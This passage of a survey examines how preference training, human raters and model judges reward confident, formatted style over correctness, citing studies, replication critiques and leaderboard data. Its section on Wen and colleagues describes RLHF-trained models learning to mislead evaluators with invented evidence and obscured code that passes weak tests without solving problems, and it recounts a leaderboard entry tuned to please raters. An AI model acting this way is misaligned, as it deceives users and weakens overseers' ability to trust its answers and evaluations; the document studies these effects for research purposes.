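The mathematics result is less surprising than it looks because the 3B model, though weak on average, solves twice as many MATH problems as the student did. The student may simply have learned from a model that was better at mathematics. The GSM8K results are harder to explain this way. The student improved from 76.0% to 79.8% when the preferred answers came from the 1.5B model, which solves 66.2% of those problems, and the rejected ones came from a 0.5B model.

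To explain how two weak models can help a stronger one, Geng and colleagues analyse a simple classifier. They represent each model as a direction and measure its skill by the cosine of its angle to the correct direction, so that a perfect model scores 1. If the better teacher's cosine is *α<sub>c</sub>* and the worse one's is *α<sub>r</sub>*, then

$$(u_c - u_r)\cdot u^{*} = \alpha_c - \alpha_r$$

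where *u<sub>c</sub>*, *u<sub>r</sub>* and *u*\* are the two teachers' directions and the correct one, each of length 1. With cosines of 0.3 and 0.1, both teachers are poor, but the difference between them still points towards the right answer by 0.2. Errors that both teachers share cancel, much as "Dodoma" did in the worked pair. The remaining errors are mostly unrelated to the student's own when there are many dimensions, so they do limited harm if training stops in time. A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, and the proof offers an intuition more than a guarantee.

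A larger gap between the preferred and rejected answers helped until it reached about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and made little difference beyond that. When the preferred answers came from a 72B model and the rejected ones from a 32B or 14B model, the student got worse. Training made both answers less likely, and since even the rejected ones were much better than the student's own, the student may have been unlearning good behavior.

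When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the better answer in each pair, it chose the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time. The student trained on GPT-4o's choices averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 when the larger model's answer was always preferred. If a rule that requires no knowledge of mathematics can replace GPT-4o, little of the student's gain can have come from GPT-4o's knowledge. Most of it must have come from the contrast between the answers and from ability the student already had, which is close to the view that fine-tuning brings out existing abilities.

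### When approval and correctness come apart

Preferences can teach a student to be correct only if whoever expresses them can tell which answer is correct. Otherwise a convincing wrong answer is rewarded as much as a right one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder to spot. RLHF usually trains a model against a reward model that predicts people's judgements. It involves no teacher model, but the incentive is the same as in preference distillation.

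In the first task, reading comprehension, a model received a long passage and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with two reward models, one built from people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other from general chat preferences. In the second task, programming, a model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests of each program. Then 35 people judged the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted as correct.

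| Setting | Rise in approval | False positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general chat | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Wen and colleagues checked whether the evaluators had become careless, and found that they spent as much time on the trained models' answers or slightly more. Before training, the reading model often weakened its case by arguing for both options. Afterwards it argued consistently for the wrong one and backed it with more believable invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead,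 the models gave more correct answers and misled people much less.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before passing them to the student. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. The student usually had no way to find the right answer, and its training could not reward it for being right, so it could only learn to sound plausible.

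Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general-chat reward. With the original code, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the student reason before it answered. This time the student learned to answer more accurately, improving from 49% to 72%.

The replication covers only one of the three settings, and not the one in which false positives rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. It had no human evaluators, so it does not show whether the corrected student's remaining errors were more convincing. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but their results don't quite support that. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the revised prompts must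 have played some part. They accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, calling it "clearly true both in theory" and in practice.

The version of the critique posted on LessWrong in December 2025 includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that the flawed reward was part of the design, because people with little time cannot check a long text either, and that they did not ask for deception in their prompts or rewards. They add that widely used training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to do otherwise. They still call the deception unintended, but accept that what counts as unintended is debatable.

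The reply is reasonable about the reward model but weak about the student. Developers do train on judgements from people who cannot check everything, although the evaluators in this study had the passage in front of them and so knew more than the reward models that stood in for people. But the student could not succeed honestly with most of the passage hidden. The original paper also described its methods as standard and did not mention the shortened passages.

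The human results remain valid for the models that Wen and colleagues trained, and nobody has repeated that part of the study. They show that a student can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate when its judge cannot check the answers. The same could happen when a teacher model grades work it cannot assess reliably. But the results are not a fair estimate of how often ordinary training has this effect on reading tasks. The programming result is more reliable. Its prompts were truncated too, but only in about a third of cases, and Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. In that experiment, the student was rewarded for passing simple tests, and it learned to pass unseen ones without solving more of the problems.

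## How human raters respond to confident answers

Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study accepted more wrong answers after a model had learned to defend its answers better. A distilled student may mislead people similarly without that training, because a confident tone is one of the first things it copies. Crowd workers rated the Berkeley team's best student close to ChatGPT. Such ratings can separate a competent student from a merely fluent one only to the extent that raters notice when a confident answer is wrong.

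### How missed errors shrink a gap in accuracy

Suppose a teacher answers 90% of questions correctly and its student 50%, and raters approve 95% of the correct answers from either model. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A model's approval is then

$$\text{approval} = A\,t + (1 - A)\,f$$

Here *A* is the model's accuracy, *t* is the share of correct answers that raters approve, and *f* is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they approve.

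| False positive rate | Teacher's approval | Student's approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for both models | 86.5% | 52.5% | 34 points |
| 70% for both models | 92.5% | 82.5% | 10 points |
| 70% for the teacher, 90% for the student | 92.5% | 92.5% | none |

Suppose raters approve a share *t* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, and these shares are the same for the teacher and the student. The gap in approval between the two models then equals the gap in accuracy multiplied by *t* − *f*. If raters approve 95% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, a 40-point gap in accuracy becomes a 10-point gap in approval. Even that gap can disappear if the student's errors are more convincing than the teacher's.

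The example assumes that raters see one answer at a time. In a side-by-side comparison, they may notice that two answers disagree and look more closely, but they still need a way to tell which one is right.

### Errors that crowd workers missed

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports the most direct test of whether tone affects raters' judgement. The researchers had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some answers, they added a hidden instruction to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", in "a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", in simple language, or in complex language.

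One prompt was a request for a sloe gin recipe. With no added instruction, a model called Command gave a recipe but described sloes as "prune plums", which are a different fruit. The cautious version said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. The assertive version opened with "Sure!" and went straight to a list of ingredients.

Crowd workers checked 1,500 answers for seven kinds of error, while other workers rated the answers' overall quality. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error or an inconsistency with information in the request.

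| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowd | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

In answers written with no added instruction, crowd workers found factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did. They found them about a tenth as often in assertive answers and more than half as often in cautious ones. The workers found fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, although the researchers found about twice as many in the assertive answers. Complex language had no such effect on how many factual errors the workers found, so confidence seems to have misled them more than complexity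 did.

The crowd workers reported inconsistencies in only 2.6% of assertive answers, compared with the researchers' 19.3%. This gap is especially telling because a worker can spot a summary that misreports an article just by comparing it with the article, which is part of the request.

Telling the models to be cautious raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% of answers, and the table leaves refusals out. If the models mostly refused requests they would have handled badly, the remaining requests were easier, which would explain part of the fall in real errors. Hosking and colleagues also noticed that cautious answers were shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. They report that including the refusals does not significantly change their conclusions.

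The researchers' own error rates are rough. If they divided their 300 examples evenly among the five conditions, they checked about 60 of each kind and found factual errors in about 12 answers with no instruction, 6 with the cautious instruction and 14 with the assertive one. They also knew what they were testing. The crowd's rates use the majority verdict of several workers, so an error that only one careful worker noticed might not be counted. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but its direction is fairly convincing because factual errors and inconsistencies follow the same pattern.

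### Why confidence also raises overall ratings

People who train or rank models usually collect a single verdict on each answer instead of a list of errors. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered an answer's overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. A student model may therefore score better with a guess than with a reply that it can't answer.

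Workers also let their general impression of an answer influence their error checks. When the researchers showed them an answer to a different prompt, the workers marked it as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. This may be why they reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones. Cautious answers received the lowest quality ratings, and workers who already disliked an answer may have been more willing to believe it was wrong.

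Across all the answers, assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. Assertiveness may not have caused the high ratings, since good answers may also sound more assured. Raters were also asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was. People usually think an answer is good if it persuades them, so the wording of the question probably produced part of the correlation.

### Whether confidence reflects certainty

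Trusting a confident answer would be sensible if models sounded confident mainly when they had good reason to be. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this with political statements that fact-checkers had labelled true or false. GPT-4 classified each statement, explained its verdict and gave an uncertainty score, which the researchers adjusted to match its actual accuracy. They call the adjusted score the model's internal certainty, although it is based on what GPT-4 reported, not directly on its token probabilities.

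A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o then scored how assertive the explanations sounded. Its scores were almost unrelated to GPT-4's certainty, with a correlation of 0.064 in the paper's text and 0.054 in its table. Human ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.145 with GPT-4's certainty, based on 1,868 ratings from 467 Americans.

Both correlations probably understate how closely GPT-4's natural tone matches its certainty, because they include two GPT-4o rewrites of every explanation, one more assertive and one less. The rewrites changed the tone but not the certainty score, which weakens any relation between the two. For the original explanations alone, the correlation was 0.194 with people's ratings and, in a separate analysis, 0.3 with the scoring model's. GPT-4's tone was therefore only weakly related to its certainty.

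A distilled student's tone is probably an even poorer guide if, as Gao argued, it copies its teacher's certainty without the knowledge behind it.

### Longer explanations and misplaced trust

Length has a similar effect on trust. In Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues' *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read a model's answer to a multiple-choice or trivia question and estimated how likely it was to be correct. The study was later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

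The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. They paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and counted how often the correct answer had received the higher estimate. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own probabilities, which the participants never saw, scored 0.75 to 0.78.

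In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that differed in length and expressed confidence. The longest typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had about nine, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Participants gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with the longest explanations and 0.57 with the shortest, a difference too small to mean much.

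One of the examples suggests why an explanation may not help. The question is what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and the correct answer is velocity. A short, confident explanation gives that answer but adds the false claim that velocity "is conserved in collisions" (momentum is). This mistake would make a reader who knows physics suspicious of a correct answer, but would probably reassure one who doesn't.

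The participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions, but the choice of questions may explain some of the overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models answered only about half correctly. Participants who were used to more reliable answers could reasonably have expected better. The choice of questions doesn't explain why they were so poor at identifying which answers were wrong.

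Participants responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. They lowered their estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure", and lowered them less for "somewhat sure". The researchers then kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's own probability, so "I am not sure" appeared only when that probability was low. These estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Much of the problem therefore lies in how models express themselves rather than in how people read them. But knowing better when to doubt the model did not make participants' own answers more accurate.

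### Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard

In April 2025, a model tuned to please raters reached second place on Chatbot Arena, the best-known public leaderboard. Users of the leaderboard, which LMArena runs, send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On April 5, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417. Maverick is a distilled student that Meta trained with the help of a much larger teacher, Behemoth.

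The version developers could download was different. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on April 8, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head contests, added the released version to the leaderboard and changed its policies.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) gives the ranks:

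| Version of Llama 4 Maverick | Rank |
|---|---|
| Experimental chat version | 2nd |
| Experimental chat version, after a correction for length and formatting | 5th |
| Released version, on April 12 | 32nd |

The published contests showed that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Correcting for length and layout lowered its rank by only three places, so the rest of its lead over the released version must have come from something else, perhaps a friendlier tone, which the correction doesn't measure, or more useful answers. The ranks don't show which, or whether the two versions differed in competence. The Decoder also cautions that score differences between models on the leaderboard are often marginal, so the difference may be smaller than thirty places suggests.

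Meta had labelled its entry experimental, and the rules did not specifically forbid customised models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta responded that it experiments with different versions and had optimised this one for chat. Developers do work this way, but Meta's announcement used the score to promote a model whose public version ranked far lower.

Developers can also raise a score by testing several versions and publishing only the best result. Votes contain some luck, so the highest score among many similar models will usually be a little too high. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena in the month before the Llama 4 release. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena puts this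 inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes arrive.

LMArena adds that helping companies identify their best models is good. New votes remove the luck, but people still vote for the same qualities. If one of 27 versions wins because users like its manner, it will keep winning, and the developer will have selected it for style.

### The effects of knowledge, time and references

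People's preference for clear writing is partly reasonable, because a well-organised answer is easier to follow and a direct one saves time. Human raters also reliably detect many faults. When Hosking and colleagues paired a suitable answer with one written for another prompt, raters scored the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time. Raters agreed with one another much more about whether an answer was a refusal (0.94 on a standard measure of agreement) than about whether it contained a factual error (0.64). They can recognise a refusal from the text alone, but may need outside knowledge or a search to find a factual error.

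Crowd workers usually have little time to check facts. Hosking and colleagues told theirs to use Wikipedia or Google, and paid them £0.60 for each pair of answers. The median pay was more than £13 an hour, so workers typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven or more kinds of error.

Source passages help people judge whether a claim is true more than a model's explanation does, at least when the explanation is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to decide whether difficult claims were true. Some saw only the claim, some also read ten Wikipedia passages, and others read an explanation ChatGPT had written from those passages.

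| What participants saw | Accuracy overall | On claims ChatGPT got right | On claims ChatGPT got wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| With Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| With ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

The passages and the explanations raised overall accuracy by about the same amount, and people read the explanations in less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, participants followed it 65% of the time and did worse than those who saw only the claim. If raters accepted 65% of wrong answers and 87% of right ones, the hypothetical 40-point gap in accuracy would shrink to a gap of about 9 points in approval.

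Some participants said they trusted the explanation because they knew nothing about the subject. Others found it convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. People were less likely to follow a wrong explanation when they saw ChatGPT's arguments both for and against a claim, or when they saw the explanation together with the passages. Neither method made them more accurate overall than showing them the passages alone.

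More time may not help unless people use it to check. Si and colleagues set no time limit, and participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Time spent was almost unrelated to accuracy (correlation 0.099). But this is weak evidence about time limits, because people chose how long to spend. If they took longer over harder claims, the difficulty of those claims would hide any benefit from the extra time.

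Expertise should matter more, since it lets a rater notice an error without searching for it. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study mostly lacked it. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. The researchers in Hosking and colleagues' study found far more errors than the crowd did, but they probably also took more care, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of expertise.

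In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) ensured that raters had expertise by letting them choose the subject. They recruited 21 people, most of whom had a doctorate or were working towards one, to test AI search tools on technical questions from their own fields. Participants typically spent five to ten minutes on each question, reading the tool's answer and its sources and comparing them with an ordinary Google search. The sessions, which also covered questions about political and social debates, produced a list of 16 limitations, including invented facts and citations that did not support the text. The study had no lay raters for comparison, and the method is expensive. Each participant received $60 for a 90-minute session, while Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for checking one pair of answers.

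## How model judges reward style, and how comparisons are corrected

Asking experts to check answers is too expensive for most comparisons, so developers often use a model judge. But presentation can bias model judges as well as human ones. In Raghavendra and colleagues' arithmetic test, GPT-4o preferred the answers of a much less accurate model 84.4% of the time.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

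Arena-Hard, a popular test with 500 difficult questions, works in a fairly typical way. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, describe the steps:

1. The judge, a version of GPT-4, writes its own answer to the question.
2. It reads two other answers, one from the model under test and one from an older GPT-4 that serves as a fixed opponent.
3. It compares them in writing and gives a verdict on a five-point scale.
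4. It repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, because judges have tended to favour one position.

The 1,000 verdicts together give the model a win rate against the older GPT-4.

A model judge has no correct answer to check against, so it can easily miss a mistake it would have made itself. Its instructions also usually don't specify how to weigh a factual error against a clear layout.

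### Why a student may please its teacher

A judge may also favour a student because it writes like the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of the base models Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged these students against each other.

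The researchers measured the bias by comparing the win rate a student got from its own teacher with the average of its win rates from that teacher and the rival's teacher. If each teacher gave its own student a 60% win rate and the other student 40%, the score would be 20%, because 60 is 20% more than the average of 50.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
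| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Four of the six scores are large, but all four involve Gemini. The scores measure disagreement between two judges, so GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, in which case each would favour the other's student as much as its own.

The bias was smaller when the judge was a related model rather than the teacher itself, averaging 8.9% for models from the same series and 2.8% for more distant members of the family. It was also much smaller for preference distillation (5.2%) than for imitation (23.6%), which makes sense because a student that learns only from a teacher's choices never copies the teacher's sentences. The bias was largest for the smallest students. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that small models may learn only features that recur often, such as format.

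The judges did about as well as guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers. A small classifier trained to tell the three teachers' students apart was right 82.4% of the time. The students' answers therefore contained traces of their teachers, and the judges may have responded to these traces without identifying their source.

### How judges weigh style against correctness

Feuer and colleagues had judges score answers separately for completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and give an overall score. Across the models they compared, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score for four judges. The correlation was 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. These figures don't prove that style decided the overall scores, because each judge gave all the scores itself and may have raised the style scores of answers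 it rated highly for other reasons.

A second experiment provides better evidence. The researchers took their top-scoring model's answers, changed them in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

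A model with a win rate of 40% would drop to about 35% if every answer contained a serious error, and to less than 2% if every answer were sarcastic. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer, while the error affected one claim. Shortening an answer can also remove useful content. Still, some of the errors changed "always" to "never", and a judge assessing correctness should have penalised them more heavily.

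Feuer and colleagues also compared judges' scores with 19 tests with known answers, covering knowledge, instruction following and safety. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on three datasets, then gave each version preference training on UltraFeedback.

| Fine-tuning data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
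| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

In every case, the judge's score rose and knowledge fell slightly. The judge's score more than doubled in two cases. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. Safety clearly improved for the Magpie model, so the judge may have been rewarding a real gain in that case.

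The claim in the paper's abstract that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures is too strong. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.40 with one collection of conventional tests, 0.51 with another, and 0.81 with users' votes on Chatbot Arena. These figures are rough because they cover only eight models, but they suggest that the judge's scores predicted popularity better than competence.

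### Newer judges and human readers

A preference for formatted answers is a bias only if the formatting doesn't help the reader. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this by giving five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one with headings, lists and bold text and the other in plain prose. He ran the experiments in mid-2025, so the judges are no longer current. Soumik and a volunteer also each read 30 of the pairs and chose the answer they would rather use.

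| Reader or judge | Chose the formatted answer | Chose plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, combined | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |

Four of the five judges chose the formatted answer more often than the people did, by 17 to 40 percentage points. GPT-4o chose it about as often as they did. (The remaining verdicts of Llama and GPT-4o were ties.)

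The estimate of how often people prefer formatted answers is uncertain. The two readers chose the formatted answer 63% and 50% of the time and agreed on only about half the pairs. Soumik estimates a margin of error of 13 points, so the true figure could be as high as 70%. At that rate, there would still be a clear gap between people and the Gemini models and a smaller one for Claude, but almost none for Llama. One of the readers had also designed the study, although the order of the answers was random.

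The preference also depended on the subject. In the full set of 50 pairs, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro always chose the formatted version of mathematics answers. For creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o favoured prose. Some of this is sensible, since a list suits the steps of a calculation better than it suits a story.

Better prompts helped only partly. Asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced Claude's net preference for formatting (the share of formatted choices minus the share of prose choices) from 0.68 to 0.49. A longer prompt that also included a scoring rubric and swapped the answers' order raised Claude's agreement with human votes on another test from 58% to 69.5%, but its net preference for formatting rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73.

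### Training a judge to resist style

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether formatting can make a judge choose a worse answer. Comparing plain and formatted versions of the same answer can't show this. The benchmark starts from pairs in which people preferred one answer. A model rewrites the worse answer to add a feature such as bold headings or a confident tone, and removes that feature from the better one. In one example, the better answer states plainly that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the worse one claims the opposite under the bold heading "Analysis Summary".

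The researchers then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. The last column covers 12 kinds of bias, including some unrelated to style, such as the order of the answers.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | All 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 10.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.2% | 42.2% | 23.3% | 26.9% |
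| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| Prometheus 7B | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% | 42.4% |

The stronger general models were least affected, though formatting still reversed more than a fifth of Claude's correct verdicts. Prometheus did worst overall, even though its developers had trained it specifically to judge.

To reduce the bias, Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs that included deliberately attractive wrong answers, and rewarded it for choosing correctly. The share of correct verdicts that it reversed fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the attractive wrong answers reduced it only to 20.7%, so those examples account for most of the improvement. However, the judge trained with them did slightly worse on four general tests of judging, by 0.7 to 3.7 points, than the one trained without them.

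After this training, the judge also showed a sign of overcorrection. It chose correctly on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the altered ones. If it had only learned to ignore the added features, the two figures should have been about the same. It may instead have learned to treat bold text or a confident tone as evidence against an answer. The benchmark can't detect that fault, because it always adds these features to the worse answer.

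### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

Another approach leaves the judge or voter alone and corrects the ratings afterwards. Leaderboards usually turn votes between pairs of models into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

*R<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>* are the two models' ratings. A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance.

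LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to Chatbot Arena in August 2024. The method adds a term to the formula for each feature of style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\frac{\ln 10}{400}(R_A - R_B) + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4\right)$$

As before, σ converts any number to a probability. Without the *γ* terms, this is the same formula as above. The four *z* values measure how the answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length,

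$$z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

so a difference of 20 tokens matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). Each *γ* measures how strongly that feature affects votes, and the computer estimates it together with the ratings.

Suppose a student model has played 200 contests against its teacher, with these invented results:

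| Length of the answers | Contests | Student's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 40 |
| Student's three times as long | 100 | 80 |
| All contests | 200 | 120 |

Without a length term, the student's overall win rate of 60% puts it 70 points ahead. Adding the term puts it 70 points behind on the same votes. The rating difference alone then determines the predicted result when the answers are equally long and *z* is 0, and the student won 40% of those contests. When its answer is three times as long, *z* is 0.5, and a *γ* of about 3.6 raises its predicted chance of winning from 40% to 80%.

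The calculation works only because the student's answers varied in length. If they had always been three times as long as the teacher's, it would have been impossible to tell from these votes how much of the preference was for long answers and how much was for the student. A real leaderboard avoids this problem by estimating *γ* from comparisons between many models, on the assumption that extra length has the same effect on votes for every model.

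On Chatbot Arena, style control moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that length had by far the largest effect.

### The October 2026 arena

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied style control to a comparison of ten assistants built from the same NVIDIA base model. Ten AI agents each had six days to build one, mostly by fine-tuning the base model on public data. Conference attendees and website visitors then compared the assistants' answers without knowing which model wrote them. NVIDIA's own assistant, made from the same base, served as a reference.

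| Assistant | Rating without style control | Rating with style control |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's own | 1,182 | 1,094 |
| Trained by GPT-6 Astra (best of the ten) | 1,161 | 1,095 |
| Trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (last of the ten) | 796 | 887 |

Style control shrank the gap between the best and worst of the ten from 365 points to 208, so the features it measures account for a large part of the original gap. It also erased the lead of NVIDIA's assistant over the Astra-trained one.

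Style control only slightly reduced the correlation between a model's typical answer length and its rating, from 0.78 to 0.72. The correction may have been too weak. Each model tended to keep to its own usual length, which made it hard to separate a preference for long answers from a preference for the models that write them. There were also only 795 usable votes, and the estimated effect of length was so uncertain that it could have been zero.

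The short answers may really have been worse. The DeepSeek-trained assistant's answers had a median length of 61 tokens, and a fifth of them were under 150 characters, which is often too short to explain anything. In a second round, the agents received the votes on their own models and had three more days to train them. The DeepSeek-trained assistant's median answer grew to 508 tokens, and with style control the assistant went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's to 35 behind. Its scores on competence tests barely changed. The Astra-trained assistant kept its position while its answers became about 40% shorter, so length alone did not determine the ratings.

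Huang, Wang and colleagues also compared the visitors' votes with automatic tests. WildBench, in which a model judges chat answers, ranked the ten assistants almost exactly as the visitors did, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation was only 0.10 for a mathematics contest with checkable answers, and the best assistant in that contest came eighth in the visitors' votes. A model judge can therefore agree closely with human voters and still be a poor guide to which assistants can solve the problems.

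### What style control removes and what it misses

The main objection to style control is that good style can be part of a good answer. In the invented example, perhaps the student wrote at length only when a question needed a full explanation, and voters chose those answers because the explanations helped. The formula would still attribute the wins to length and lower the student's rating. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem, noting that worked reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. They propose randomised trials, which could vary length while holding the content fixed.

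The correction can also miss much of what people mean by style. It counts tokens and formatting marks, so it can't distinguish a friendly answer from a cold one with the same length and formatting. For instance, it moved the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick down only three places. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extension that adds an emoji count and a five-step sentiment scale from very negative to very positive. The same objection applies to this extension, and Arena concedes that positive answers may also tend to be better. Neither version measures expressed confidence, which the Berkeley student learned faster than any other feature.

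### Rewriting answers in one style

Researchers can also try to remove stylistic differences before the comparison instead of estimating their effect. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used a third model to rewrite both answers in the same humorous style. Judges then favoured their own answers less. On the paper's measure, this bias fell from 8.4% to 5.9% for a 7B Qwen judge and from 2.0% to 1.2% for a 72B one.

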